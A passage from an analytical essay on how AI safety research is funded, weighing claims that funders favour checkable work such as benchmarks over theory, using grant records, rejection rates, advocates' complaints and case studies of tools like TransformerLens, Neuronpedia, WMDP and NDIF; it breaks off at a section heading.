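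Wei Dai's argument also depends on the doubtful assumption that leaders will delay a release until the dangers they understand are fixed. Dai thinks that fixing such a danger can do harm, because it brings the release forward. If leaders do wait, a test that reveals a new danger is very valuable, since it gives them another reason to wait. If they don't, the test loses most of its value, but Dai's objection to fixing well-known problems also fails, because the fix no longer brings the release forward. It is therefore hard to oppose practical safeguards on Dai's grounds while also dismissing tests because leaders will ignore the results.

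Still, something like Dai's worry applies when a company treats a passed test as evidence of safety. In the example, 2% of all models are dangerous and pass. A reckless company would have released them anyway, so the test does no harm there. But a cautious company that waits for evidence of safety would release them only because they passed. Open Philanthropy partly anticipated this by asking for tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a strong score would be compelling evidence that a model could do serious harm. Such a test still misses some dangers, but it does less damage as long as nobody treats a low score as permission to release.

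### One tool, many users

A shared tool can be worth more than any single project that uses it. In a hypothetical example, a software library costs $500,000 to build and $150,000 a year to maintain, or $1.1 million over four years. It saves each regular user 50 hours a year, and an hour of a researcher's time is worth $75.

| Regular users | Hours saved in four years | Value of the time | Cost per hour saved |
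|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,000 | $0.3M | $275 |
| 74 | 14,800 | $1.11M | $74 |
| 200 | 40,000 | $3M | $27.50 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | $15M | $5.50 |

With 74 users, the library saves time worth about as much as it cost, and with 1,000 it saves almost 14 times that. A funder can come out ahead even if most libraries attract few users. If it pays for three and one attracts 200 users while the others attract 20 each, it spends $3.3 million and saves time worth $3.6 million. One library with 1,000 users would save enough to cover its own cost and that of a dozen libraries nobody used. The calculation leaves out other benefits, such as comparable results. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered money for infrastructure that many evaluators could use, as well as for benchmarks.

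The benefit depends mostly on the number of users, which a funder can't check in advance. The funder can confirm that the library exists and passes its tests, but both would be true whether it had 20 users or 1,000. The benefit of a tool whose completion is easy to check can therefore be nearly as uncertain as the benefit of a theory, even though the tool is certain to be delivered.

Critics have two good replies. The first is that the hours saved are worth only as much as the research they go into. If only a third of the time that 200 users save goes to research that matters, the value falls from $3 million to $1 million, which is less than the library costs. Wentworth would put the useful share far lower for most of the field. The second is that the calculation favours work that can be shared, which includes plenty of work that is hard to measure. A standing pool of study participants would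 save many oversight researchers from recruiting their own, and a common multi-agent environment would save people who study bargaining between AI systems from building their own. A good definition in agent foundations is also available to everyone and needs no maintainer. The argument is therefore a reason to fund infrastructure, but not a reason to prefer interpretability and evaluation tools.

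### Protection against self-deception and favouritism

A grantmaker who backs a theorist on a hunch may believe for years that it was a good bet, because nothing forces a public test that could prove the theory wrong. Gietelink Oldenziel reported that Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of mainstream alignment research, thought people easily trick themselves with philosophically beautiful ideas. Shai said that turning an idea into an experiment or a working model is one of the main ways to test yourself against reality. His advice was for researchers, but it applies at least as well to funders, who usually understand the idea less well.

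A funder with no product to examine has to rely more on its opinion of the applicant. *What's wrong with grantmaking* quotes criteria that include what an applicant's references look like and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. These criteria are sensible, but they are much easier to meet for someone who has worked with well-known people in the field. An unknown programmer can instead show a working prototype that a stranger can run, while an unknown theorist has only a manuscript, which few people can judge.

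This protection is limited because most of the checking happens after the funder has paid. An outsider has to earn the funder's trust before then, and proposing a benchmark is not enough to do that. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, says that many funders stick to narrow, established areas and that some demand long track records. If this is right, a preference for familiar kinds of product can itself shut out newcomers.

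Grantmakers may also come from a small circle. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, named four colleagues to show that recent graduates could do the job. A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. But lukeprog also reports that much of the team's success in starting new organisations has come from finding people outside its networks. That search relies heavily on a grantmaker's judgement and has little to do with checkable products.

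Measures can also mislead a funder. Rising downloads feel like progress whether or not anyone is safer, and CVE-Bench met its specification even though its grading code had faults. Checkable outputs protect a funder better against paying for nothing than against paying for the wrong thing, which is what the critics accuse funders of doing.

### Too few grantmakers, founders and maintainers

Some people in the field think the argument about research areas overlooks the real shortage, which is of grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and expects them to be directing more than $1 billion a year soon, or roughly $17 million to $33 million each. According to lukeprog, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and when the organisation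 hires one fewer, the money usually goes unspent for another year. The 80,000 Hours career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend. Its author used to work at Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so the guide is not independent support.

The best evidence comes from *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, an insider's account. The technical team tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and it judged that the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If good proposals had been scarce, the extra grants should have been worse. However, the team was assessing its own grants, and an earlier statement from the same organisation suggests that good proposals were scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there when it was called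 Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held it back, but said the staff had been somewhat surprised at how few excellent, ready-to-go projects they found when they looked for missed opportunities.

Readers of lukeprog's post were sceptical. Scott Alexander, a writer and sometime temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations he thought could use another $10 million well. They included METR and Apollo, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. If Alexander is right, evaluation groups could still make good use of more money, even though funders supposedly favour them. He also asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't copy the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary staff investigate for a month or two and then give away millions.

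In reply, lukeprog didn't discuss the five by name but listed reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might want donors other than Coefficient Giving, or have uses for more money that are worthwhile but don't meet Coefficient Giving's standard. It might also have received a grant too recently to be reviewed again, or be waiting for someone to have time to review it. Only the delays in reviewing come from a shortage of staff. Coefficient Giving chooses how high to set its standard, and critics can reasonably ask whether it has chosen well.

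Marcus Abramovitch tried to check the claim with arithmetic. He assumed about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, and thought one grantmaker should be able to handle more than that. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the comparison should use the number of people who could be working on safety if somebody funded them. Abramovitch was not convinced. He argued that if good projects are scarce and money is plentiful, some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

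Founders are the other group in short supply. Coefficient Giving increasingly picks a gap, finds someone to lead a new organisation and helps them start it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. According to lukeprog, it closed one of its requests for proposals to make room for this work. That does not fit well with a simple preference for work that is easy to check, since a published call is a more convenient way to buy a specified product. Even so, several projects on lukeprog's wish list are measuring tools or organisations that would use them, including a scorecard for AI companies, better ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning and more outside auditors.

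The shortage of grantmakers probably hurts hard-to-judge work the most, so it doesn't replace the complaint about legibility. *Three positive updates* says that if Coefficient Giving is neglecting an area, a likely reason is that it lacks the staff to consider that area or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. Hazell has also said that AI safety funders now investigate grants less rigorously than a year earlier. In the earlier example of a fair funder, if hurried reviews doubled the variance of reviewers' errors, funded projects per thousand proposals would fall from 132 to 110 for benchmarks and from 13 to about one for theory. Hiring more grantmakers would help theory only if some of them could judge it.

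Funders have cheaper ways to get more from their existing staff. One reader of lukeprog's post suggested part-time outside reviewers, who are standard in other fields. *We're building grantmaking ai public funding infrastructure* proposes a public database of projects and applicants, because each funder currently maps the field separately and every applicant repeats the same pitch to each funder. The argument about many users applies to this database too, since funders would share it.

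Upkeep is easy to neglect because its results are hard to see, which is closer to the critics' complaint. A new library has a launch date, but a maintainer succeeds largely by keeping things from breaking, as with TransformerLens, an interpretability library that passed from its creator to another maintainer. In the invented example with 200 users, suppose that the number of users would halve each year without maintenance. The library would then save time worth $1.4 million instead of $3 million, so $600,000 of upkeep is worth about $1.6 million. That is a return of about $2.70 per dollar, almost as much as the $2.80 from each dollar spent on building. A funder who pays only for new tools would miss nearly all of that return, even within the research areas it is said to favour.

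## What grant records and researchers' complaints show

People on both sides of this dispute tend to assume that most of the money goes to interpretability and evaluation tools, and public records partly support this. By autumn 2024, most of the technical safety money that Open Philanthropy had listed for that year was for evaluations. But interpretability hardly appears in grant records, perhaps because companies and investors pay for so much of it.

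### Open Philanthropy's benchmark year

About two months before the end of 2024, someone outside Open Philanthropy used its grants database to sort that year's $28 million in technical safety grants by research area. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68%, or about $19 million. The other $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and several smaller areas. Technical funding excluding evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

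The reader sorted the grants in a few hours, mostly by title, and acknowledged that this led to errors. Titles also make some kinds of work easier to identify than others. A grant called "LLM Hacking Benchmarks" is easy to classify, but a grant that supports a professor's research could be for almost anything.

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy agreed with most of the analysis and attributed the tilt to the November 2023 call for benchmarks, which led to CVE-Bench and accounted for much of the year's technical funding. The grantmaker added that the year wasn't over and that the website didn't yet show every approved grant. The $28 million was therefore a modest underestimate, and comparing it with the totals for 2022 and 2023 was unfair.

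The count was more than a modest underestimate. Open Philanthropy put its 2024 spending on technical safety at about $50 million, close to the $46 million in its chief executive's later letter. If the $50 million covers the same kind of work as the count, the count missed about $22 million. Evaluations would then make up 38% of the full year's money if none of the missing grants were for evaluations, and 82% if all of them were. The fall in other technical funding is even less certain. If all the missing money went to that other work, the drop since 2022 would be only about 30%.

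A small staff could also produce a lopsided year. For a time after November 2022, Open Philanthropy had only one person whose main job was funding technical research projects. With a staff that small, one large call can supply most of a year's grants, whatever its subject. The next large call, in 2025, was much broader and covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on it in five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. It offered anything from credits for running AI models to seed money for new organisations. The planned spending exceeded the total in the 2024 count, so the mix could have changed a good deal within a year, but nobody seems to have repeated the count.

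But Open Philanthropy chose the subject of the 2023 call before anyone applied. If it favoured checkable work that year, it probably did so when it made that choice, and a careful audit of how it judged the applications could find nothing wrong.

The reader who made the count also concluded that very little of the money went towards making sure that anyone builds AI systems safely. This conclusion depends heavily on definitions. The reader separated "direct" work, such as interpretability, robustness, control and theory, from "investment", whose benefits come later and which includes field-building, forecasting and evaluations. Most of the money went to investment. The reader worried that evaluations would be very good at showing when dangerous systems had emerged, but would not prevent them or cause anyone to act.

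The grantmaker rejected this part, arguing that although evaluations don't supply new techniques for making AI safer, they show what models can do and how quickly that is changing, which can persuade people to adopt safeguards that take time and money. Someone who accepts this argument could reasonably count evaluations as direct work, which would raise the direct share from a minority to at least 68% of the money. The dispute is about whether developers respond to test results, which classifying grants can't settle. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy funded a lot of technical training and field-building through a separate programme. Including those grants would raise the share for field-building and lower the share for evaluations.

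### Interpretability with hardly any grants

A dataset compiled in 2026 covers many more funders and runs from 2005 to mid-2026. Its 79 itemised entries total $763.6 million. Field-building is the largest area, at $326.1 million. Evaluations account for $96.7 million, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025, and interpretability for $1.04 million. That is about 93 times as much for evaluations as for interpretability, which fits poorly with the charge that funders favour both kinds of tool.

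Most of the evaluation money is budgeted for running public institutions rather than awarded as ordinary grants. Four government bodies account for $76 million of it: the AI safety institutes of Canada, Australia and the United States, and the European Union's AI Office. Without them, the evaluation total is $20.7 million. Canada's figure is a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and Australia's is 29.9 million Australian dollars over four. These budgets are weak evidence of how a foundation chooses between two proposals.

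A different decision has the opposite effect and lowers the total for evaluations. The dataset counts as field-building the £100 million (about $125 million) that the UK government gave its AI taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. Testing models is a large part of the institute's work, so someone else could have counted the whole sum under evaluations. Private investment makes a bigger difference to interpretability. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models, raised $50 million in one venture round, almost 50 times the total for interpretability grants. Gray Swan, which works on AI security and testing, raised $40 million.

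| Way of counting | Evaluations | Interpretability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As compiled | $96.7M | $1.04M | 93 to 1 |
| Without the four government bodies | $20.7M | $1.04M | 20 to 1 |
| As compiled, with the UK taskforce under evaluations | $222M | $1.04M | 213 to 1 |
| As compiled, plus the Goodfire and Gray Swan rounds | $137M | $51M | 2.7 to 1 |

Evaluations come out ahead in every row, but the margin varies. Investors also want a return, so their money doesn't show what philanthropists prefer. It could still affect what philanthropists fund, since a foundation has less reason to fund interpretability if a company will pay for it.

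The dataset also has a serious gap in its records of Open Philanthropy's grants. It lists only $1.5 million in evaluation grants from Open Philanthropy, yet one award to Stanford from the 2023 benchmark call was for $2.9 million, and the count of 2024 grants shows about $19 million. The itemised entries for Open Philanthropy add up to $177 million, while its published annual totals for technical safety come to about $305 million. Someone who relied on this dataset alone would conclude that the largest funder in the field had funded very little work on benchmarks.

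The compiler also compared each area's funding with its number of published papers, using a keyword search of an online archive. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its grant money would predict from the average across all areas, which made it look like the most severely underfunded area in the comparison. Including a single investment, the Goodfire round, lowers that figure to roughly 0.8, meaning interpretability had slightly more money than its papers would predict.

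Agent foundations has a larger share of the money than of the papers, as do scalable oversight and governance. For agent foundations, this is the reverse of what critics would expect. But few papers used the term "agent foundations" before 2024, although the research is much older, and theorists often publish on forums and personal sites that the search didn't cover. A small amount of money can therefore look generous beside the small number of papers found. The high ratio of money to papers could also reflect the slow pace of theoretical work. The ratio can't show whether another dollar for theory would do more good than another dollar for a benchmark.

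### What "general support" pays for

Grants are harder to sort when they fund an organisation instead of a project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, nearly all for "general support". An outside breakdown by cause puts about $29.4 million under AI, $2.6 million under biosecurity and most of the rest under mixed work. Its author looked up each recipient's recent activities and, where an organisation worked in two areas, averaged a low and a high estimate. The AI estimates were $28.2 million and $30.6 million, so the broad picture is fairly reliable. The breakdown doesn't separate spending on software from spending on theoretical work, and general support grants don't show how to divide the two.

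The list of grants does show that this fund pays for theory. Wentworth's research, the Eisenstat Research Program, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and the Agent Foundations Field Network together received about $1.24 million, or 3.6% of the round. METR, one of the best-known evaluation groups, received $548,000, of which $428,000 depended on other donors giving too. The theory total excludes $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which founded agent foundations as a field but turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Including that grant would more than double the total with money that mostly pays for something other than theory.

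These amounts also don't show that the fund rates theory above evaluations. Its evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and a computer program combines their answers. METR's modest sum may reflect how much it could raise elsewhere. A bias would show in the estimates for the next dollar, but the published list gives only the resulting amounts. Those can also change for reasons unrelated to a research area. In October 2026, according to Manifund, the fund withdrew a new recommendation for Wentworth because it objected to his public statements, so a count of that year's theorists would be one too low.

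Large research organisations pose the same problem on a bigger scale. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, lists commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others for both research and field-building. FAR.AI decides how much of this to spend on tools. If one database filed all of it under field-building and another filed all of it under technical research, both would be partly wrong, and their totals for each category that year would differ by over $30 million.

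Even a grant for a named project can end up in a misleading category. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. The forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its fund also takes money from philanthropists. The 2026 dataset classifies the whole round as evaluations, but at least four of the projects involve multi-agent research or human participants, which critics say lose out to evaluations. One project is about overseeing networks of AI agents, and another studies how agents in a group punish each other for breaking rules. Two more measure how people perform with help from AI, and one of these also builds a benchmark. The classification could therefore make funding for multi-agent and human-participant research look like evidence that funders favour evaluations.

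Grant records leave out almost all spending inside AI companies. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* describes estimating global spending by adding up the donations of the major safety funds, but this method omits the salaries and computing power that companies devote to their own safety teams. For example, a list of philanthropic grants would not show what Google DeepMind spent on building Gemma Scope. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team in 2023, largely for scalable oversight, and disbanded the team in 2024. Few grants could have affected oversight research as much as that decision, but funding tables can't include the promise because OpenAI attached no dollar figure to it.

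Some grantees also prefer to stay private. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues at the Long-Term Future Fund reported that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report on them publicly. People outside the fund can't tell whether these grantees were theorists, advocates or people who didn't want their employers to know about the grant.

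### What the newest lists add

Trace, Manifund's public database, tracks over 4,500 grants and $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003. It can divide the money by cause, but the causes are broad, and Manifund (2026) warns that an AI assigned most of the labels and some may be wrong. Where a funder doesn't report its donations, Trace uses a best guess. It estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million in total, and itemises 9% of that. Trace is therefore useful for looking up who funded METR, but it is a poor measure of how much of the field's money goes to benchmarks.

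Coefficient Giving's public grant lists lag behind its decisions. On 1 November 2026, its two main lists showed about $287 million in grants for the year, although it had committed $352 million in August alone. The missing grants include some of its largest ever, so anyone who repeated the 2024 exercise from the database today would again be sorting an incomplete year, with far bigger gaps than before.

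Four large recent grants that Coefficient Giving has described publicly give a rough idea of what a complete list might change. They are the $160 million for Resolution, the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute, $68 million for Epoch AI, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which is known for its work on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Epoch's grant is the closest to evaluation, since it pays for benchmarks and data as well as economic research. Even if all of it counted as evaluation, that category would make up about 22% of the four grants' total of roughly $308 million. Funders tend to announce their boldest grants, and a few very large grants are weak evidence about hundreds of smaller ones. But these four are enough to make the 68% figure a poor guide to how Coefficient Giving spends its money now.

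Schmidt Sciences ran separate funding calls in 2026 for interpretability, multi-agent safety and the science of trustworthy AI. The results may help answer this question once they are out, but by November Manifund had found no announced awards from any of the calls.

### Applications that nobody counts

Researchers hear about things that grant databases leave out, such as rejected applications, plans that people rewrote to look fundable and proposals that people never wrote because they expected a refusal.

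One supporter of more theoretical research reported meeting two people who had more or less burned out in jobs they could tell wouldn't matter. Both would have preferred theoretical work, but the jobs were elsewhere. The same person complained that Open Philanthropy's size leads other donors to believe technical research is covered, when theory is mostly missing from its portfolio. Another commenter, after talking with funders, thought that most of them relied on fairly superficial signs of quality and didn't look deeply into technical details. Databases wouldn't show any of this, but the evidence is thin. Two such cases of burnout could be found in any field with more ideas than jobs, and neither commenter counted how often such things happen.

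A funder's own admission is better evidence. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announces the winners of a programme that supports projects in many fields, of which AI safety is only one. The programme received 654 applications and funded 42. According to the announcement, some good ideas missed out because the evaluators couldn't examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable. Theorists say something similar happens to them. But evaluators who reject an idea they can't assess may be acting sensibly, like the fair funder who discounts unreliable scores. The announcement also mentions conflicts of interest and a lack of money.

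High rejection rates would produce many complaints even without bias. The table combines figures from several rounds. The corrigibility fund pays for research on AI systems that accept correction, a subject close to agent foundations. Grantmaking.ai is a smaller programme that takes applications from across AI safety.

| Funding round | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | about 870 | 327 | 37% |
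| AI Safety Fund, December 2025 | over 100 | 11 | under 11% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round, 2026 | over 100 | 8 | under 8% |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |

The AI Safety Fund asked mostly for evaluations and the corrigibility fund for work that is much harder to check, yet both turned down around nine in ten applicants. This is weak evidence because the first gave away over $5 million and the second $132,000, and the quality of the applicants may have differed. But the corrigibility fund does show that people apply when offered money for difficult conceptual work. If researchers flinch from hard problems, as Wentworth suggests, few should have applied, though some of the hundred applicants may have proposed an easier version of the problem.

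At grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 applications, but the programme had money for only 33. At least 58 projects went unfunded even though a reviewer had understood them well enough to recommend them. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which its organisers wrote before that round, argued that established funders overlook many small projects and independent researchers because the sums are too small or the people are outside their networks. If that is right, some theorists go unfunded for reasons that would apply equally to a lone programmer with a useful library. The organisers were promoting a service for these applicants, but the number of endorsed projects left unfunded gives their argument some support.

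Complaints are also a biased sample. Rejected applicants have an interest in blaming the funder's taste, and they have usually read only their own proposal. Theorists who write about AI safety tend to be active on the forums where these arguments take place, while a university engineer whose benchmark failed to win a grant may never have heard of those forums. Grantees have good reason not to criticise Coefficient Giving in public, because it supplies so much of the field's money, and people who have left AI safety seldom come back to explain why. The number of complaints could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of the problem.

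Even if every complaint were accurate and came from an excellent researcher, the complaints wouldn't establish a bias. In the earlier example of a fair funder, about 23 of the thousand projects in each group have a true value above 2. The funder holds both groups to the same bar, yet it rejects about 21 of these theory projects and, on average, fewer than one of these benchmarks.

*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) recommends charities to donors, drawing on two rounds of evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It encourages readers to back other organisations that they consider better, "especially if they're illegible or obscure". thezvi evidently expects a published list to miss some good work of this kind. This falls well short of showing how much good work funders miss, but it carries more weight than a rejected applicant's complaint because it comes from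 an experienced evaluator.

Favaloro reports that Open Philanthropy looked for missed opportunities and found few projects ready to start. This is evidence against the critics' belief that many good proposals are waiting for money. But a theorist starting on a hard problem is almost never ready in that sense, because they may spend the first year working out what the project is. A search for projects that could start at once would miss much of the work that critics care about, and staff would honestly report finding little.

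### Advocates who want more measurement

Political advocates have a different complaint, which is hard to reconcile with the theorists'. An American who had run a group that lobbied Congress on AI estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. On this view, another paper adds little because researchers have already produced a dozen good policy ideas, and nobody is turning them into draft laws or pressing legislators to pass them. The advocate blamed the make-up of the grantmaking teams, estimating that they employed about four people with an academic outlook for each one with a background in advocacy. Such teams may find research easier to appreciate, and may know the researchers personally.

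The advocate also looked up the careers of AI safety staff at five institutional funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None of the staff seemed to have made grants for a philanthropic organisation outside effective altruism. The essay's main point was that these funders judged governance proposals informally and without written criteria. The funders saw the essay a week before publication, and several people sent corrections, but the advocate thought none affected that point. The advocate had never learned how many bills donors expected the group to influence for $2 million, or how many meetings and press mentions would have counted as success.

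The proposed remedy is a written scoring system. The advocate had spent years helping to run competitions for homelessness funding. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Where numbers were unsuitable, independent judges awarded points using detailed written criteria. AI safety funders could do something similar and overrule the score as long as they explained why.

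If the advocate's facts are right, they are evidence against legibility bias. A funder can easily confirm that a governance paper exists, but the advocate objects that nobody knows who is meant to read these papers or how reading them would reduce the danger. Meetings with congressional staff and amendments to bills are at least as easy to count, so a funder who simply wanted checkable results might well prefer the lobbyists. Familiarity explains the pattern better, because former researchers can recognise good research but may not know how to judge lobbying.

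Theorists would have reason to fear this remedy, since one who expected to spend two years on a definition might score nothing. Points for apartments work well because apartments are most of what a homeless person needs from the programme. A meeting with an official is much less closely tied to preventing an AI catastrophe, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that paying for meetings would produce more meetings and less of whatever makes them useful. The advocate concedes that results in AI governance are distant and speculative and that funders would have to find substitute measures, which weakens the comparison with housing. Writing down the criteria would still let outsiders criticise them.

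Funders have other reasons to be careful with political work. The managers who closed the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026 partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, according to Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers said that year that they didn't want to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI. They also asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose balance of benefit and harm was disputed. A failed attempt to prove a theorem wastes money, but a clumsy campaign can also make later campaigns harder, so a cautious funder could hold advocacy to a stricter standard for reasons unrelated to measurement.

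Not every funder neglects it, either. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, its second-largest award, along with $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. Together, the three received more than twice as much as the four recipients of agent foundations funding combined.

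## What the funded libraries, benchmarks and feature dictionaries cost and delivered

Philanthropists give interpretability little money, but their grant totals don't show whether the field's tools needed more money or made AI safer. Two of the most widely used tools depended at times on small donations and unpaid work. The two best-documented benchmarks each received more in one grant than the early fundraising appeals for those tools raised.

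### TransformerLens

TransformerLens is a free library for looking inside a language model while it runs. A researcher can run a sentence through the model, save the numbers that any layer produces, replace them with those from a different sentence and see whether the answer changes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote it because the existing tools frustrated him.

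Small grants have supported the library since 2023. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked on Manifund for $10,000 for two months of work and $3,000 for a junior colleague. He said that $30,000 would keep the library going for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested the appeal, paid for the two months. He disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his own projects would benefit. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because few people other than a specialist tool's users can judge it well. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year.

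One supporter of the appeal noted that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Some of these projects are probably abandoned, but the library doesn't need many active users to justify its cost. At the rates in the appeal, the two developers would cost $78,000 a year. If each regular user saves time worth $3,750 a year, as in the earlier example of a shared library, 21 users would save enough to cover that cost.

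Most of the upkeep came from the decision, in versions 1 and 2, to rebuild every supported model inside the library so that analysis code written for one model would work on all of them. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding new models the biggest difficulty in those versions. Each new type of model took a lot of work, any difference between the rebuilt model and the original could introduce errors, and the library fell behind the models that people wanted to study. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, leaves the original model as it is and adds a small adapter that gives its parts standard names. It supports 48 types of model and about 9,000 individual models, up from about 200 in the previous version, although the developers have not verified all of them from end to end.

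Meyer had stepped back by then. Jonah Larson, a software engineer who knew Meyer from an earlier job, took over as main maintainer in February 2026 and finished the release. The handover went well, but if Meyer hadn't known anyone suitable, hundreds of projects could have been left relying on a library that nobody maintained.

### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Neuronpedia is a website where researchers can browse the parts of a model, read a label for each and test the labels on their own text. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023 as a game in which players tried to explain the function of individual neurons, the units that make up a model's layers. After Lin had built a working demonstration, Austin Chen of Manifund gave him $2,500 for it and estimated that the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates.

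Chen's reasons for the grant fit the critics' account well. He praised the site's polish, said that web apps were among the things he felt most confident judging, and admitted that he had little sense of whether the game would help AI safety. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored better than GPT-4's, but that the game addressed only one part of one research question. In early 2024, Lin dropped the game and turned the site into a general platform for interpretability researchers. Chen now considers the grant one of his most prescient. He correctly judged that Lin could build good software, but he could inspect only the game, and the later platform was what became useful.

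The money ran out during this change. In February 2024 Lin was paying the bills himself, doing every job on the site and working more than 70 hours a week. He requested $250,000 for a year in a Manifund proposal, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. About $90,000 was for taxes, and the rest was for servers, contractors and living costs. He said the total was close to the minimum needed to keep the site running. The Long-Term Future Fund then gave a grant, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment team also contributed.

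In July 2023, Joseph Bloom received a $25,000 grant. He had been working as an independent researcher for six months, and the grant paid for another six. By Manifund's account, he used the time to release SAELens, a library for training and using feature dictionaries, and to work with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, among other projects. He now leads the model transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

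Large laboratories came to rely on Neuronpedia too. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published work there on tracing how models reach their answers. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey used the site to host a demonstration of a newer method for reading a model's intermediate concepts.

Manifund tells these stories while raising money, and it chose them because they went well. The grants for Neuronpedia, Bloom and a benchmark total $217,500, about 4% of the $5.2 million its regrantors have given away. A fair estimate of what such grants achieve would have to include the other 96%. The stories are better evidence of how useful tools begin. Nanda built TransformerLens for his own research, Lin had a working site before any grant, and Bloom was paid as a researcher. A funder who paid only for products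 specified in advance might have missed all three.

### A benchmark and a public computing service

The third grant was closer to an ordinary purchase. In January 2024, Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 from his Manifund regranting budget to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate. It paid consultants to write about 3,600 questions, at roughly $53 each, on knowledge that could help someone attack computers or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The result was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Manifund calls it the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Hendrycks was also an author of the benchmark's paper, so this grant too came from someone close to the project.

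The National Deep Inference Fabric hosts large open models on shared computers and lets researchers inspect and change the models' internal workings remotely, through a programming tool called NNsight. The US National Science Foundation provided $9 million for it in 2024. Volunteers or small donors could not easily build the service themselves.

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) explains that academics need NDIF because hardware and engineering demands put research on the internals of the largest models, those beyond about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), out of reach for most of them. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Holding them takes at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the space needed for the experiment. Bau also argues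 that most safety efforts test for problems people can anticipate, while open access to a model's internals helps researchers respond to problems nobody expected. If he is right, some infrastructure that is easy to check also helps with problems nobody could have specified in a grant proposal.

| Tool | Main payers | Known sums | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Nanda and other small donors | $13,000 for two months; $30,000 sought for the rest of 2025 | Over 500 dependent repositories |
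| SAELens | Manifund's regrantors | $25,000 for six months of its creator's research | Researchers working with feature dictionaries |
| Neuronpedia | Manifund, then several larger funders | $2,500 at first; $250,000 a year sought in 2024 | Academics, independent researchers and large laboratories |
| WMDP | Hendrycks's regranting budget | $190,000 | Researchers working on unlearning |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | US National Science Foundation | $9 million | Academics studying large open models |

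The funding figures for the first three tools are too incomplete to total, but they strongly suggest that philanthropists did not spend lavishly on interpretability software. They don't prove that the tools were badly underfunded either, since each received money in time to survive. Tools that failed for lack of money are much harder to find, because no users remain to describe what happened.

### Launch and upkeep

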